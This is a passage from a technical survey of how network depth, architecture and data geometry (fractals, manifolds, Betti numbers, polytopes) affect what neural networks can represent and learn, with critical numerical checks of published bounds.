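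A shallow network's accuracy depends on which gaps hold the negative examples. Let P(j) be the accuracy of a classifier that labels the gaps removed in the first j rounds negative and everything else positive. If the two classes are equally common, P(0) = 1/2 and P(n) = 1. If many negatives lie in the large early gaps, P(j) rises quickly and a shallow network does fairly well. But if all of them lie in the tiny gaps removed in the last round, P(j) stays at 1/2 until j = n, and a shallow network can hardly beat guessing.

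Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that training a deep network then stalls at initialization. For large n, a network with random weights probably has no kink inside any interval left after round n − 1, so it is linear on each one. In every such interval, positive and negative examples are equally common and have the same average position. Their contributions to the gradient therefore cancel, leaving a gradient of exactly zero and an error of 1/2.

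The proof assumes one-dimensional data, small random weights, biases of 1/2, and a gradient averaged over the whole distribution, and it covers only the starting weights. The paper concludes that every gradient-based algorithm will fail, but this doesn't strictly follow, because training on samples moves the weights away from their starting values. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss is almost as flat near the starting weights as it is at them.

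The theorem also requires extremely fine detail. For width 10 and a 5% chance of exception, its formulas first guarantee both a perfect network and a zero gradient at 34 rounds and 69 layers. The intervals are then about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ long, shorter than the spacing between double-precision numbers just below 1.

The experiments are closer to practice. They used fractals of five rounds in the plane, with 50,000 training examples. The table gives the best test accuracy over all widths up to 400:

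| Fractal | Coarse data, 1 hidden layer | Coarse data, 5 hidden layers | Fine data, 5 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| Cantor set in the plane | 74% | 99% | 93% |
| Pentaflake | 76% | 90% | 68% |
| Vicsek | 68% | 86% | 59% |

Depth helped on all four fractals when the data were coarse, and fine detail hurt on three of them. On another distribution over the planar Cantor set, five layers reached only 76% accuracy. Expressivity can't explain that drop, because there were weights that would have done much better. The coarse Cantor data spread the negatives evenly over the five rounds, so each round's gaps hold a tenth of all examples. Weights that are 99% accurate on these data would therefore be about 95% accurate or better on any other mixture of the rounds. Training found such weights only when the data included enough coarse detail.

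Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient training of a deep network fails whenever shallow networks can barely beat guessing. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves part of this conjecture, for inputs spread uniformly over a cube of fixed dimension. If even very wide networks with two hidden layers cannot do slightly better than guessing, then gradient descent on the whole distribution, from standard starting weights, barely improves a deep network in any polynomial number of steps. The theorem covers Telgarsky's sawtooth, the function that shows the advantage of depth most clearly, so gradient descent cannot learn it.

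The proven condition requires only that shallow networks beat guessing by a small amount, and meeting it doesn't guarantee success. Depth can still make a large difference, as with the planar Cantor set. Photographs fit this pattern. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a network with a single hidden layer did far better than guessing on new CIFAR-10 images, and a deep convolutional network did much better still.

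### More expressive language models

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token (a word or part of one) draw on all earlier tokens. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as is widely conjectured, a transformer of fixed depth cannot track the result of an arbitrarily long series of swaps, such as lines of code that exchange values among five variables. Some recurrent layers, which update a memory of fixed size token by token, can track it. But they can't look up an entry in an arbitrarily long list, which attention can do.

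In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of layer and prove that a hybrid can follow a pointer through a series of swaps and then look up the entry it points to, which neither kind can do alone. Their recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, multiplies its memory by a matrix of the form I − 2βkkᵀ, apart from a decay factor, where k is a unit vector and β lies between 0 and 1. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, the matrix swaps two entries. Without the factor 2, it averages them, which loses their order.

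Small models trained on these tasks behaved as the theory predicts. As the series of swaps grew, the hybrid still followed them almost perfectly, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without the factor 2, the hybrid's accuracy dropped to 36% after 128 swaps, compared with 20% for guessing.

To test on natural text, Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights on about 6 trillion tokens. It closely matches Olmo 3, an existing transformer, except that recurrent layers replace three quarters of the attention layers. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer.

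They also trained models with 60 million to 1 billion weights under matched conditions and fitted the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights and D here is the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. They project that a hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion, although 70 billion is far beyond the size of the models they fitted.

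The ability to follow swaps probably did not cause these gains on natural data. At 1 billion weights, the transformer scored 0.682 bits per byte on a mix of mathematics, code and questions (lower is better), the hybrid 0.669, and the hybrid without the factor 2 0.667. Removing the factor, which ruined performance on the formal task, therefore made no real difference on text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge a possible conflict with their theory, but note that the layer might exceed transformers in other ways even without the factor.

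The theoretical explanation treats language as many separate tasks and assumes that tasks an architecture cannot express take more data to learn, or are never learned as well. Better scaling follows from this assumption, so the theory is not evidence that the assumption is true.

The hybrid's advantage also depended on the benchmark. On a test with contexts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9, but it scored 76.9 when it used the same method of extending the context as Olmo 3. After further training on instructions and preferences, it led Olmo 3 on MMLU by 73.6% to 69.1% but solved 10.2% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, compared with Olmo 3's 20.4%. The training recipe came from Olmo 3 and may not suit the hybrid.

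### Richer logic in the training problems

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, also report that expressiveness helps, but they mean the expressiveness of the logic used in the training problems. They kept the architecture the same throughout, so their results are not evidence that more expressive architectures do better. In each problem, the model is given facts and rules and has to pick which of four statements follows from them. They varied the depth of the proof and used five logics, from simple "if-then" rules to rules with "and", "not", "or" and "for all".

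Qwen3-4B, a transformer with about 4 billion weights, was trained by reinforcement learning until it solved 90% of new logic problems. The number of training steps this took grew as a power of the proof depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training for the simplest logic and six times as much for the richest.

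Training on the richest logic also raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning from 49.39% to 60.05%. With the two simplest logics, accuracy levelled off at around 52%. When every logic was given about 100 training steps, the gain still rose from 2.32 points for the simplest to 6.33 for the richest, so longer training doesn't explain the whole difference. These results are evidence about natural tasks, but they concern the choice of training data for a fixed architecture.

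The results also show that failure at long reasoning need not come from limited expressivity. The model writes out its intermediate steps, so the limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass doesn't directly apply. Training on deeper proofs increased the depth it could handle, but even the models trained on the deepest proofs fell to chance accuracy at about three times their training depth.

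## Network size that grows with the intrinsic dimension

Yarotsky's construction covers the whole D-dimensional cube with patches. If the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension d, the patches only have to cover the manifold. For a target function with s bounded derivatives, about ε^(−d/s) patches, instead of ε^(−D/s), are then enough for error ε. But the network still receives D coordinates and has to compute the point's position on the manifold from them.

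### The construction, step by step

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, show how a ReLU network can do this for a smooth, bounded manifold with reach τ > 0. Their construction has five steps:

1. Cover the manifold with patches. Each patch is the part of the manifold inside a ball of radius r, where r is less than τ/2 so that the patch can't bend back on itself. The number of patches is at most about the manifold's volume divided by r^d, times the average number of patches that overlap at a point. For a circle of radius 1, seven patches are enough.
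2. Project each patch onto the flat space tangent to it at its centre. This linear map replaces D coordinates with d. At the top of the circle, it keeps the horizontal coordinate and drops the vertical one.
3. Determine which patches contain the input. The projection can't show this, because the top and bottom of the circle have the same horizontal coordinates. The network therefore computes the squared distance from the input to the centre of each ball, and applies a steep ramp that is 1 well inside the ball and 0 outside.
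4. Approximate the target on each patch. Smooth weights that add up to 1 split the target into one part per patch, and each part fades to zero at the patch's edge. Each part depends on only d coordinates, so a grid of Taylor polynomials in d dimensions can approximate it.
5. Multiply each patch's approximation by its ramp and add up the results. The ramps are inexact only near the edges of the patches, where the parts are almost zero anyway.

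A ReLU network can only approximate multiplication, which it can do by approximating squares, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. It approximates x² on the interval from 0 to 1 with the sum x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …, where T is Telgarsky's sawtooth. Each further term cuts the largest error to a quarter, so the number of layers needed for error ε only has to grow like log(1/ε).

The whole network has at most

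c · (ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε) + D log(1/ε) + D log D)

neurons and weights. The constant c depends on d, s, the reach, the volume and extent of the manifold, and the smoothness of the coordinates and weights, but not on D. The terms with D come from the projections and distances, which use all D coordinates.

The survey *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier four-layer network by Shaham and colleagues whose size also depends only weakly on D. But according to Chen and colleagues, that network's size grows like ε^(−d/2) even for targets with more than two derivatives, so their own network is smaller when s is above 2.

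### Where the ambient dimension can return

Schmidt-Hieber (2019) independently reached nearly the same bound in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*. His network has on the order of ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε) nonzero weights, none larger than 1 in absolute value. It approximates curved coordinate maps instead of projecting each patch linearly.

A coordinate map is a function of D inputs, so if it has γ derivatives, approximating it to within ε by the general method takes about ε^(−D/γ) weights. This is no more than ε^(−d/s) only if γ is at least sD/d, which means at least 237 derivatives for D = 3,072, d = 26 and s = 2. Schmidt-Hieber assumes derivatives of every order, so his exponent is correct, but the constants in his theorem depend on D. His bound for general functions of D inputs contains the factor (D + γ + 1)^(D + 3), which exceeds 10^10,000 for D = 3,072.

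A bound whose exponent depends only on the intrinsic dimension d can still be useless if its constant grows exponentially with the ambient dimension D. Wu and Maggioni (2026), in *The Manifold-Index Model*, count such constants as part of the curse of dimensionality.

### One neuron per flat piece

A forerunner of these results, *Efficient Representation of Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Basri and Jacobs, 2016), gives a more efficient way to compute coordinates on some manifolds. These manifolds consist of flat pieces joined in a chain, with a hyperplane through each joint that has all the earlier pieces on one side and all the later ones on the other. Each additional piece then requires only one more hidden neuron.

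For example, suppose a chain runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1). The neuron max(0, x₁) gives the distance travelled along the first segment and stays at 1 on the second. The neuron max(0, x₂) is zero on the first segment and gives the distance along the second. Their sum is the position along the whole chain.

In general, K pieces of dimension d take K + d − 1 hidden neurons. For a long chain of two-dimensional pieces in 3,072 dimensions, the network has about 0.1% more weights than the number of parameters needed to describe the chain. Basri and Jacobs built such networks for a rolled-up sheet, which they divided into 14 pieces, and for computer-generated views of a face, which they divided into seven. They set all the weights by hand, using the known position of each point or the known camera angle, so the examples don't show that training would find these weights.

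### The bounds in numbers

A CIFAR-10 image has ambient dimension D = 3,072. With ε = 0.1 and s = 2, the term ε^(−D/s) is 10^1536. If the images have intrinsic dimension d = 26, which is close to one published estimate, ε^(−d/s) is 10^13. The terms that depend on D add only about 32,000.

This is a very large reduction, but 10^13 is still far too large to be informative about practical networks. The fully connected network that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 had about 1.7 million weights. At the same accuracy and smoothness, the leading term is that small only if d is about 12. This excludes the constant c, which can grow exponentially with d because it depends on the number of patches.

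The result also depends heavily on ε. A classifier only needs an error below 1/2, and with ε = 1/2 the same term is 2^13 = 8,192. We therefore can't use the formula to predict the size of a classifier unless we also know the constant.

The corresponding bounds on the amount of training data are just as far from practice. If each example gives the target value plus noise, the mean squared error of Chen and colleagues' estimator after n examples is at most of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)) log³ n. Schmidt-Hieber proves the same rate. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound falls to a typical error of 0.1 at about 10^15 examples for d = 26 and s = 2, compared with the 50,000 training examples in CIFAR-10.

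Both results are about the network with the lowest training error among all networks of a given size and sparsity. Schmidt-Hieber calls finding this network "extremely hard if not infeasible", so the theorems don't describe the network that gradient descent produces.

### Classes with a gap

Bounds for smooth functions, like those for continuous functions, apply to classes with a gap between them. If the two class manifolds are a distance g apart, the label is constant near every point on them. All its derivatives along the manifolds are therefore zero, so it is as smooth as any theorem requires. A constant matches the label exactly on each patch, so no fine grid is needed.

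The difficulty is then the number of patches. The joint reach of the two classes is at most g/2, so the patches in Chen and colleagues' construction must have a radius below g/4. If the gap determines the reach, halving the gap multiplies the number of patches by about 2^d, or 67 million for d = 26.

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives the same dependence by a different route. It requires the target to be smooth on the whole D-dimensional space, including the gap. A function that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance g has s-th derivatives of order g^(−s). Scaling the function so that these are of order 1 also reduces the permitted error from ε to εg^s. The leading term becomes (εg^s)^(−d/s) = ε^(−d/s) · g^(−d), so a larger s weakens the dependence on ε but leaves the factor g^(−d) unchanged.

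For separated classes, the distance calculation in step 3 is enough by itself. Cover class 1 with N balls of radius g/2 whose centres c₁, …, c_N lie on class 1. Every point of class 1 is within g/2 of some centre, and every point of class 0 is at least g from all of them. The squared distance to a centre is ‖x‖² − 2cᵢ·x + ‖cᵢ‖², so the network has to approximate ‖x‖² only once. An approximation q(x) with error at most g²/8 takes on the order of D log(D/g²) neurons if the coordinates are bounded. After that, one neuron per ball is enough:

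max(0, 7g²/8 − q(x) + 2cᵢ·x − ‖cᵢ‖²).

All N of these neurons output 0 on class 0, and at every point of class 1 at least one outputs g²/2 or more. Their sum multiplied by 2/g² is therefore 0 on class 0 and at least 1 on class 1, which classifies every point correctly.

The number of balls, N, is more than 10^37 if class 1 is a flat 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the gap is 0.1. Even then, a single neuron is enough if a hyperplane separates the two classes.

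The factor g^(−d) is harder to avoid for an architecture that has to separate every pair of classes with gap g on a given manifold. Points spaced g apart on the manifold can have any labels and still form two classes with a gap of at least g. The architecture must fit every such labeling, so its VC dimension is at least the number of points, which grows like g^(−d).

### Classes that touch or overlap

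Without a gap between the classes, the label is no longer continuous, but the balls can still classify most of the data. We can leave out the points of class 1 that are within a distance t of class 0 and cover the rest with balls of radius t/2. The network can then misclassify only the points left out. If these make up at most a share C·t of the data, on the order of t^(−d) balls give an error rate of at most C·t. Assumptions like this one, which limit how much data lies near the class boundary, are called margin conditions.

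In other data the classes overlap, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. For example, a badly written digit could be a 4 or a 9. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Besov Function Approximation and Binary Classification on Low-Dimensional Manifolds*, model this overlap with the probability η(x) that an input x belongs to class 1. They assume that η varies smoothly along the manifold instead of using a margin condition. This smoothness excludes classes that meet at a sharp boundary.

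Their networks are convolutional with skip connections. They measure performance by the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), where y is 1 or −1 and f is the network's output. For the network with the lowest loss on n training examples, they prove that the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

C · n^(−s/(2s + 2·max(s, d))) · log⁴ n.

The constant C grows only like D log D, so the ambient dimension D is a minor factor here. But for s = 2 and d = 26, the exponent of n is −1/28. Even ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2^28, or about 270 million, times as many examples. The bound never falls faster than n^(−1/4), however smooth η is.

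The guarantee for the error rate is weaker still. By a standard inequality, the error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most the square root of twice the excess logistic loss. Halving this bound would require a training set 2^56 times as large.

### A lower bound from the manifold alone

*Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds* proves a lower bound with the same exponent, d/s, for compact manifolds. The bound applies to any class of functions, including neural networks, and is stated in terms of the class's pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of points that can each be given a threshold so that functions in the class go above and below the thresholds in every combination.

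The proof for s = 1 packs the manifold with N disjoint balls of radius r, where N is at least of order r^(−d). Placing a bump of height proportional to r on each ball, pointing either up or down, gives 2^N functions. Among them are at least 2^(N/16) functions, any two of which differ on at least a quarter of the balls. A class with pseudo-dimension n contains at most about Aⁿ functions that differ this much, for some constant A that depends on d. If n is much smaller than N, the class can therefore only approximate at least one of the bump functions with an error of order r. Reaching error ε requires a pseudo-dimension at least of order ε^(−d), or ε^(−d/s) for functions with s derivatives.

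A lower bound on pseudo-dimension gives only a loose lower bound on the number of weights, because the pseudo-dimension of a very deep ReLU network with W weights can grow like W². For d = 26, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 3 million weights, up to constants, while Chen and colleagues' network uses on the order of 10^13. They cite another lower bound that matches their network's size up to a logarithmic factor, but it assumes that the weights change continuously with the target function.

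The constants in the theorem depend on intrinsic properties of the manifold, such as its volume and internal curvature, not on how it lies in the surrounding space. A circle and a tightly coiled loop of the same length therefore have the same lower bound. The upper bound of Chen and colleagues is larger for the coiled loop because the loop has a smaller reach. The spirals show that coiling can require a larger classifier, at least with one hidden layer, so a bound based only on intrinsic properties can miss part of what makes the data hard to classify.

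### Data near a manifold

Photographs contain noise from the camera sensor, so at best they lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Suppose every input is within ρ of its class manifold, and the two manifolds are g apart. The inputs may fill D-dimensional tubes, but the construction with balls still works as long as ρ is less than g/2. If balls of radius g/2 − ρ cover the manifold of class 1, every input of class 1 is within g/2 of some centre, and every input of class 0 is at least g − ρ from all of them. The number of balls grows like (g/2 − ρ)^(−d), so the exponent is still d.

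However, the condition on ρ is hard to satisfy in high dimensions. Noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate moves a point by about σ√D. For D = 3,072 and σ = 0.01, that is about 0.55, so the gap would have to be larger than 1.1.

Basri and Jacobs bound the error that noise causes in the coordinates their chain network computes. If the noise is perpendicular to the chain and too small to push a point across a hyperplane, the error is at most e^(cT) times the size of the noise, where T is the total angle in radians through which the chain bends and c depends on the angles between the hyperplanes and the pieces. With c = 1 and a total bend of 45 degrees, the factor is about 2.2. For a chain that nearly folds back on itself, the factor can be arbitrarily large.

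Approximating a more general target off the manifold requires an assumption about how the target behaves there. Schmidt-Hieber considers inputs with extra coordinates that don't affect the target, such as background pixels. The set of inputs can then have full dimension D, but the required network size still grows like ε^(−d/s), where d is the dimension of the part that does affect the target. According to Chen and colleagues, Cloninger and Klock studied ReLU networks for targets whose value at an input depends only on the nearest point of the manifold.

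Wu and Maggioni make the same assumption about the target in the Manifold-Index Model. The inputs fill a tube around an unknown manifold, and the tube's radius is smaller than the manifold's reach, so every input has a unique nearest point on the manifold. The average response depends only on that point, so it can vary along the manifold's d tangent directions but stays the same when an input moves perpendicular to the manifold within the tube.

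Their method first estimates these directions from inputs with similar responses, then predicts by averaging over neighbourhoods that are narrow along the manifold and extend across the whole tube. A neighbourhood of width b along the manifold contains about n·b^d of the n examples, whereas a ball of radius b would contain about n·b^D. The mean squared error falls like n^(−4/(d+4)), up to logarithms, the same rate that Chen and colleagues prove for data exactly on the manifold with s = 2. If the scales of the model stay fixed, the number of examples required grows only polynomially with D. The number of calculations is also polynomial, so the guarantee applies to a method that can be run in practice.

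The method is a form of local regression, so the result gives no bound on network size, and it doesn't carry over easily to classification. The theorem requires at least as many outputs as the manifold has dimensions, so a single output is enough only for a curve. The response must also change in every direction along the manifold, except at finitely many points, because the method finds the tangent directions from those changes. When the classes are separate, the label is constant along each class manifold, so the method can't find any of these directions from it.

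## A size bound that counts both holes and curvature

The network sizes in the theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Schmidt-Hieber depend on the dimension and geometry of the data, but the data's Betti numbers do not appear in them. Yao and colleagues prove a bound that includes both the reach τ and the sum β of the Betti numbers.

### The theorem

The data lie on two disjoint d-dimensional manifolds in D-dimensional space, M₁ for class 1 and M₀ for class 0. β counts the pieces and holes of M₁ only. τ is the joint reach of both manifolds, so it is at most half the gap between the classes. For any ε > 0, there is a ReLU network with mean squared error at most ε whose number of neurons is at most of order

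d²β²/ε + τ^(−d²/2) · log^(d/2)(1/(τδ)) + D · τ^(−d) · log(1/(τδ)).

The network's depth grows like log β + d log(1/τ), apart from a smaller term. With a threshold of 1/2, every misclassified point has a squared error of at least 1/4, so a network with ε = 0.01 misclassifies at most 4% of the data.

The quantity δ comes from a sampling condition. The construction starts with n points drawn uniformly from the manifold. Balls of some radius r < τ/2 around these points have to cover the manifold and have the same Betti numbers. By a theorem of Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, this happens with probability above 1 − δ if

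n > λ₁ · (log λ₂ + log(1/δ)).

Here λ₁ is the manifold's volume divided by the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r/4, with a small correction for curvature, and λ₂ is the same with r/8. For d = 3, volume 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 2.1 million points are enough. These points only mark positions on the manifold and aren't used for training, although the theorem calls them a training set. Anyone who knew the manifold could choose them by hand, which would remove δ from the bound.

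The theorem covers a family that Yao and colleagues call thickened 1-manifolds. A line segment thickened in d − 1 further directions becomes a solid ball, up to stretching and bending, and a closed loop becomes a solid ring. The family contains everything built from finitely many such pieces by gluing them together or placing them side by side, such as a thickened knot or a pretzel. It excludes hollow spheres and the surface of a doughnut. Data could lie on a doughnut's surface if the images of a class varied with two angles that each run through a full circle. Yao and colleagues justify the restriction by citing principal curves, a statistical method that assumes data cluster around a curve.

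### From the data to balls and solid rings

The network has three stages:

1. **Projection onto a triangulated copy.** Segments, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts (simplices) join nearby sample points and form a copy of the manifold. The network sends each input to the nearest point of this copy. This takes about nD neurons, because it uses all D coordinates and compares the input with all n sample points. Since n is of order τ^(−d) log(1/(τδ)), this gives the term with D.
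2. **Mapping to a standard shape.** The standard shape consists of balls and solid rings in d-dimensional space and has the same holes as the data. Each sample point gets a position in it, and the network moves the rest of each simplex along linearly, so the midpoint of two sample points goes to the midpoint of their new positions. The cost is proportional to the number of simplices. The proof takes this to be about n^(d/2), which gives the term τ^(−d²/2) log^(d/2)(1/(τδ)).
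3. **Classification.** A separate small network recognizes each ball or ring of class 1. For a ball of radius r, it adds up approximate squares of the coordinates and compares the sum with r², using at most 4d²r²/ε + 2d + 2 neurons. There are at most β balls and rings, and their errors add up, so each network has to be accurate to ε/β. That takes about d²β/ε neurons per piece, or d²β²/ε in total.

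Suppose class 1 is a single thickened loop. Coiling it more tightly lowers the reach, so the first two stages need more points and simplices. The coiled loop still maps to one plain ring, so β stays at 2 and the last stage does not change. Adding a second loop raises β to 4 and makes the last stage four times as large.

Holes and reach are not fully independent, however, because fitting more separate pieces into a bounded space limits how large the reach can be. For example, the union of a hundred separate pieces inside a three-dimensional unit cube cannot have a reach above about 0.18.

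### The terms in numbers

The following values are for β = 10, ε = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and D = 3,072, without constants and logarithms:

| Term | d = 3 | d = 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Holes: d²β²/ε | 90,000 | 6.8 million |
| Curvature: τ^(−d²/2) | 31,600 | 10^338 |
| Projection: D · τ^(−d) | 3.1 million | 3 × 10^29 |

For d = 26, roughly the dimension assumed for CIFAR-10 above, the curvature term is more than 300 orders of magnitude larger than the others, so doubling the number of holes would not noticeably change the bound.

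Even for d = 3, the omitted factors are large. With the 2.1 million sample points from the example above, the projection stage takes on the order of 6 billion neurons instead of 3.1 million. The curvature term is also too small, because the number of simplices in the proof is n^(d/2) with the exponent rounded up, and the theorem leaves out the rounding. For d = 3 the exponent should be 2 instead of 1.5, which raises the curvature term from 31,600 to a million.

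### Does the bound need β?

A large β does not by itself mean that a large network is needed, as with the 30 rings in one half of the plane. For example, a hundred separate balls of class 1 could lie on one side of a plane in three-dimensional space, and a single ball of class 0 on the other. The hole term would be 9 million for ε = 0.01, but one neuron would be enough to separate the classes. Swapping the class names would reduce β from 100 to 1 without changing the task.

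The hole term is unnecessary even when the classes are entangled. The standard shape must have the same pieces and holes as the data, but these can go anywhere in d-dimensional space. If all the balls and rings for class 1 are on one side of a hyperplane and all those for class 0 are on the other, a single neuron can replace the last stage, and β disappears from the bound. The second stage, whose size depends on the number of simplices, has then already separated the classes. The β term therefore reflects the size of one particular construction rather than how hard the classes are to separate.

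The curvature term is also unnecessary. Since the classes are at least 2τ apart, the simpler network for separated classes works here too. It covers class 1 with balls of radius τ and uses one neuron per ball, which takes on the order of τ^(−d) balls. For d = 3, volume 1 and τ = 0.1, a few thousand balls are enough. With D = 3,072, computing the squared length of the input takes roughly another 35,000 neurons, up to a constant. This network makes no errors and also works for hollow spheres.

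Earlier bounds for smooth functions apply to the classification problem that Yao and colleagues study, because their assumption of a positive joint reach guarantees a gap between the classes. Yao and colleagues argue otherwise, because the target jumps from 0 to 1.

Some steps of the proof also need repair:

- The formula for a solid ring is correct only in three dimensions. In the plane it describes two separate discs, and in four dimensions it describes a thickened sphere, which has no loop.
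- The network for a ball ends in a steep ramp at the ball's surface, and the proof overlooks that a steep ramp magnifies earlier errors. If the data crowd around both sides of the surface, the stated size is not enough. A gap between the standard shapes of the two classes would avoid this.
- The sampling condition assumes that a small ball around any point of the manifold contains nearly as much volume as a flat ball of the same radius. At the surface of a solid ring it contains only about half as much.

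These repairs probably leave the form of the bound unchanged.

### An experiment with up to ten holes

The theorem is the same in the preprint that Yao and colleagues posted in October 2024 and in the version published in April 2025. The published version adds a fourth author, Lingjie Yi, and an experiment on the hole term.

Yao and colleagues built solid shapes with one to ten holes from overlapping rings in three-dimensional space. They drew 10,000 points per hole from a box around each shape and labelled each point by whether it was inside the shape. They widened a five-layer ReLU network until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. The number of neurons needed had a correlation of 0.97 with β². They suggest that the hole term may be tight in practice.

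The data do not support a square law in particular. β ranges only from 2 to 11, where β and β² have a correlation of 0.98. If network size were proportional to β, β² would therefore have fitted the data at least as well. When the researchers repeated the experiment with thinner rings, the fitted line was 6.99β² − 49.6, which gives about −22 neurons for a shape with one hole.

The number of training points also grew with the number of holes, so the tasks differed in both. Smaller networks might be able to represent the same shapes, because the experiment recorded only the width at which training succeeded.

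Unlike in the example with a hundred balls, holes matter in this task because points of the other class lie inside them. But the two classes touch, so their joint reach is zero and the main theorem doesn't apply. At most, the experiment tests the bound for the last stage. The thinner rings needed larger networks for the same number of holes, so even here β alone did not determine the network size.

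### Counting flat faces

Yao and colleagues describe their bound on network size as the first to use a manifold's Betti numbers. However, Lee and Ye (2023), in *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths*, had already used Betti numbers to bound the widths of networks for shapes with flat sides. In their example, a flat cut divides a cuboid into two pieces, which together have two tunnels and three enclosed hollows (β₀ = 2, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 3). A network with hidden layers of 34, 7 and 2 neurons can approximate this shape as closely as desired.

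*Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset* (Lee, Mammadov and Ye, 2024) develops this into a general method. It starts with one class inside a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. If the other class stays some distance away from the polytope, one hidden layer with one neuron per face is enough to separate the two.

The proof divides the polytope into pyramids that have the faces as bases and meet at the input x. If x is inside, their volumes add up to the volume of the polytope. For a unit square, the pyramids are triangles, and the sum of their areas is

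[max(0, x₁) + max(0, 1 − x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, 1 − x₂)]/2.

This equals 1 everywhere in the square and is larger outside, for example 1.25 at the point (1.5, 0.5). A threshold slightly above 1 therefore separates the square from everything beyond a small margin.

More complicated shapes can be built by adding some polytopes and subtracting others. The network then has one neuron per face in the first hidden layer and one per polytope in the second. A hexagon with a pentagonal hole takes 11 neurons in the first layer and 2 in the second. For two interleaved spirals in the plane, Lee and colleagues found a cover with four polytopes and 20 faces in total, so 24 hidden neurons are enough.

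For a convex polytope from which prism-shaped pieces have been cut, they also state the widths in terms of Betti numbers. If every piece has at most m faces, the first layer needs at most mβ neurons and the second needs β. With m = 6 and β = 10, the total is at most 70 neurons, whereas the hole term of Yao and colleagues is 90,000 for d = 3 and ε = 0.01. The bound grows linearly in β instead of quadratically, but it applies only to flat-sided holes of this kind, and a curved hole may need many faces.

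Beshkov's 2026 construction creates holes in the set of a network's outputs, and the network's size also grows linearly in the Betti numbers. The construction uses 24 hidden neurons to produce two loops and two hollow spheres joined at a point.

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound. A network with two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons can handle every shape of this type with a given β only if n₂(n₁ + 1) is at least 2β − 2. For β = 100 and layers of equal width, each layer needs at least 14 neurons. The proof places all the holes in a row and counts linear pieces along a line through them, much like the argument for the spirals. The bound therefore applies to the hardest arrangement, and other shapes with the same β can need fewer neurons.

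Training sometimes produces these constructions. When Lee and Ye trained a network with the suggested widths on the hexagon with a pentagonal hole, the 11 neurons of the first layer lined up with the 11 edges. Lee and Ye stress that such results depend heavily on the starting weights.

### Equal Betti numbers, different networks

A filled triangle and a filled crown in the plane each consist of one piece without holes, so they have the same Betti numbers. Lee and Ye prove that a single hidden layer of three neurons can approximate the triangle but not the crown.

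Lee and colleagues show that this problem affects every architecture. They take any bounded shape that the architecture can classify and attach a long zigzag band to it. The band adds no holes, so the Betti numbers stay the same. But if the band has more teeth than the architecture can have linear regions, a straight line across the teeth enters and leaves the class too many times for the network to classify the new shape correctly with any choice of weights.

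A bound on sufficient size therefore cannot depend on β alone. It must also include a geometric quantity such as the reach, which has to shrink as more teeth fit into the same space. A bound can omit β, however, as the size bound for the network of balls does by using the dimensions, volume and reach of the data.

### Image classes as polytopes

Lee and colleagues also used their method to look for polytopes in real image datasets. They trained networks whose parts each represent one polytope, and removed unneeded neurons. They aimed to separate one class from all the others with 99.99% accuracy on the training and test images combined.

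A single polytope with four faces was enough for the handwritten zeros in MNIST. No class in MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) needed more than two polytopes. From these results, they conclude that hidden layers of 47 and 10 neurons are enough to classify all ten digits, and layers of 178 and 12 for CIFAR-10. They take the small numbers as a sign that real data are geometrically simple.

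For CIFAR-10, that conclusion does not follow. A class has 6,000 images in 3,072 dimensions. If the images are in general position, a very thin slab around a hyperplane can contain any 3,072 of them and no others, like the ridges that fit arbitrary labels. Each slab is a convex polytope with two faces, so two slabs with four faces in total can cover any 6,000 images, even if their labels are random. The polytopes that Lee and colleagues found for the first CIFAR-10 class have 29 and 3 faces, so these counts are not evidence that the class has a simple shape.

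The MNIST result is more informative. Each digit has about 7,000 images in only 784 dimensions, so the same construction needs at least eight slabs, or 16 faces, for any of the ten classes, whereas the polytopes found for the digits have four to eight faces. The true labels therefore allow a simpler description than this construction gives for arbitrary labels. Because the method also fitted the test images, the face counts do not show how accurately these small networks would classify new digits.

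## How many class manifolds a linear readout can separate

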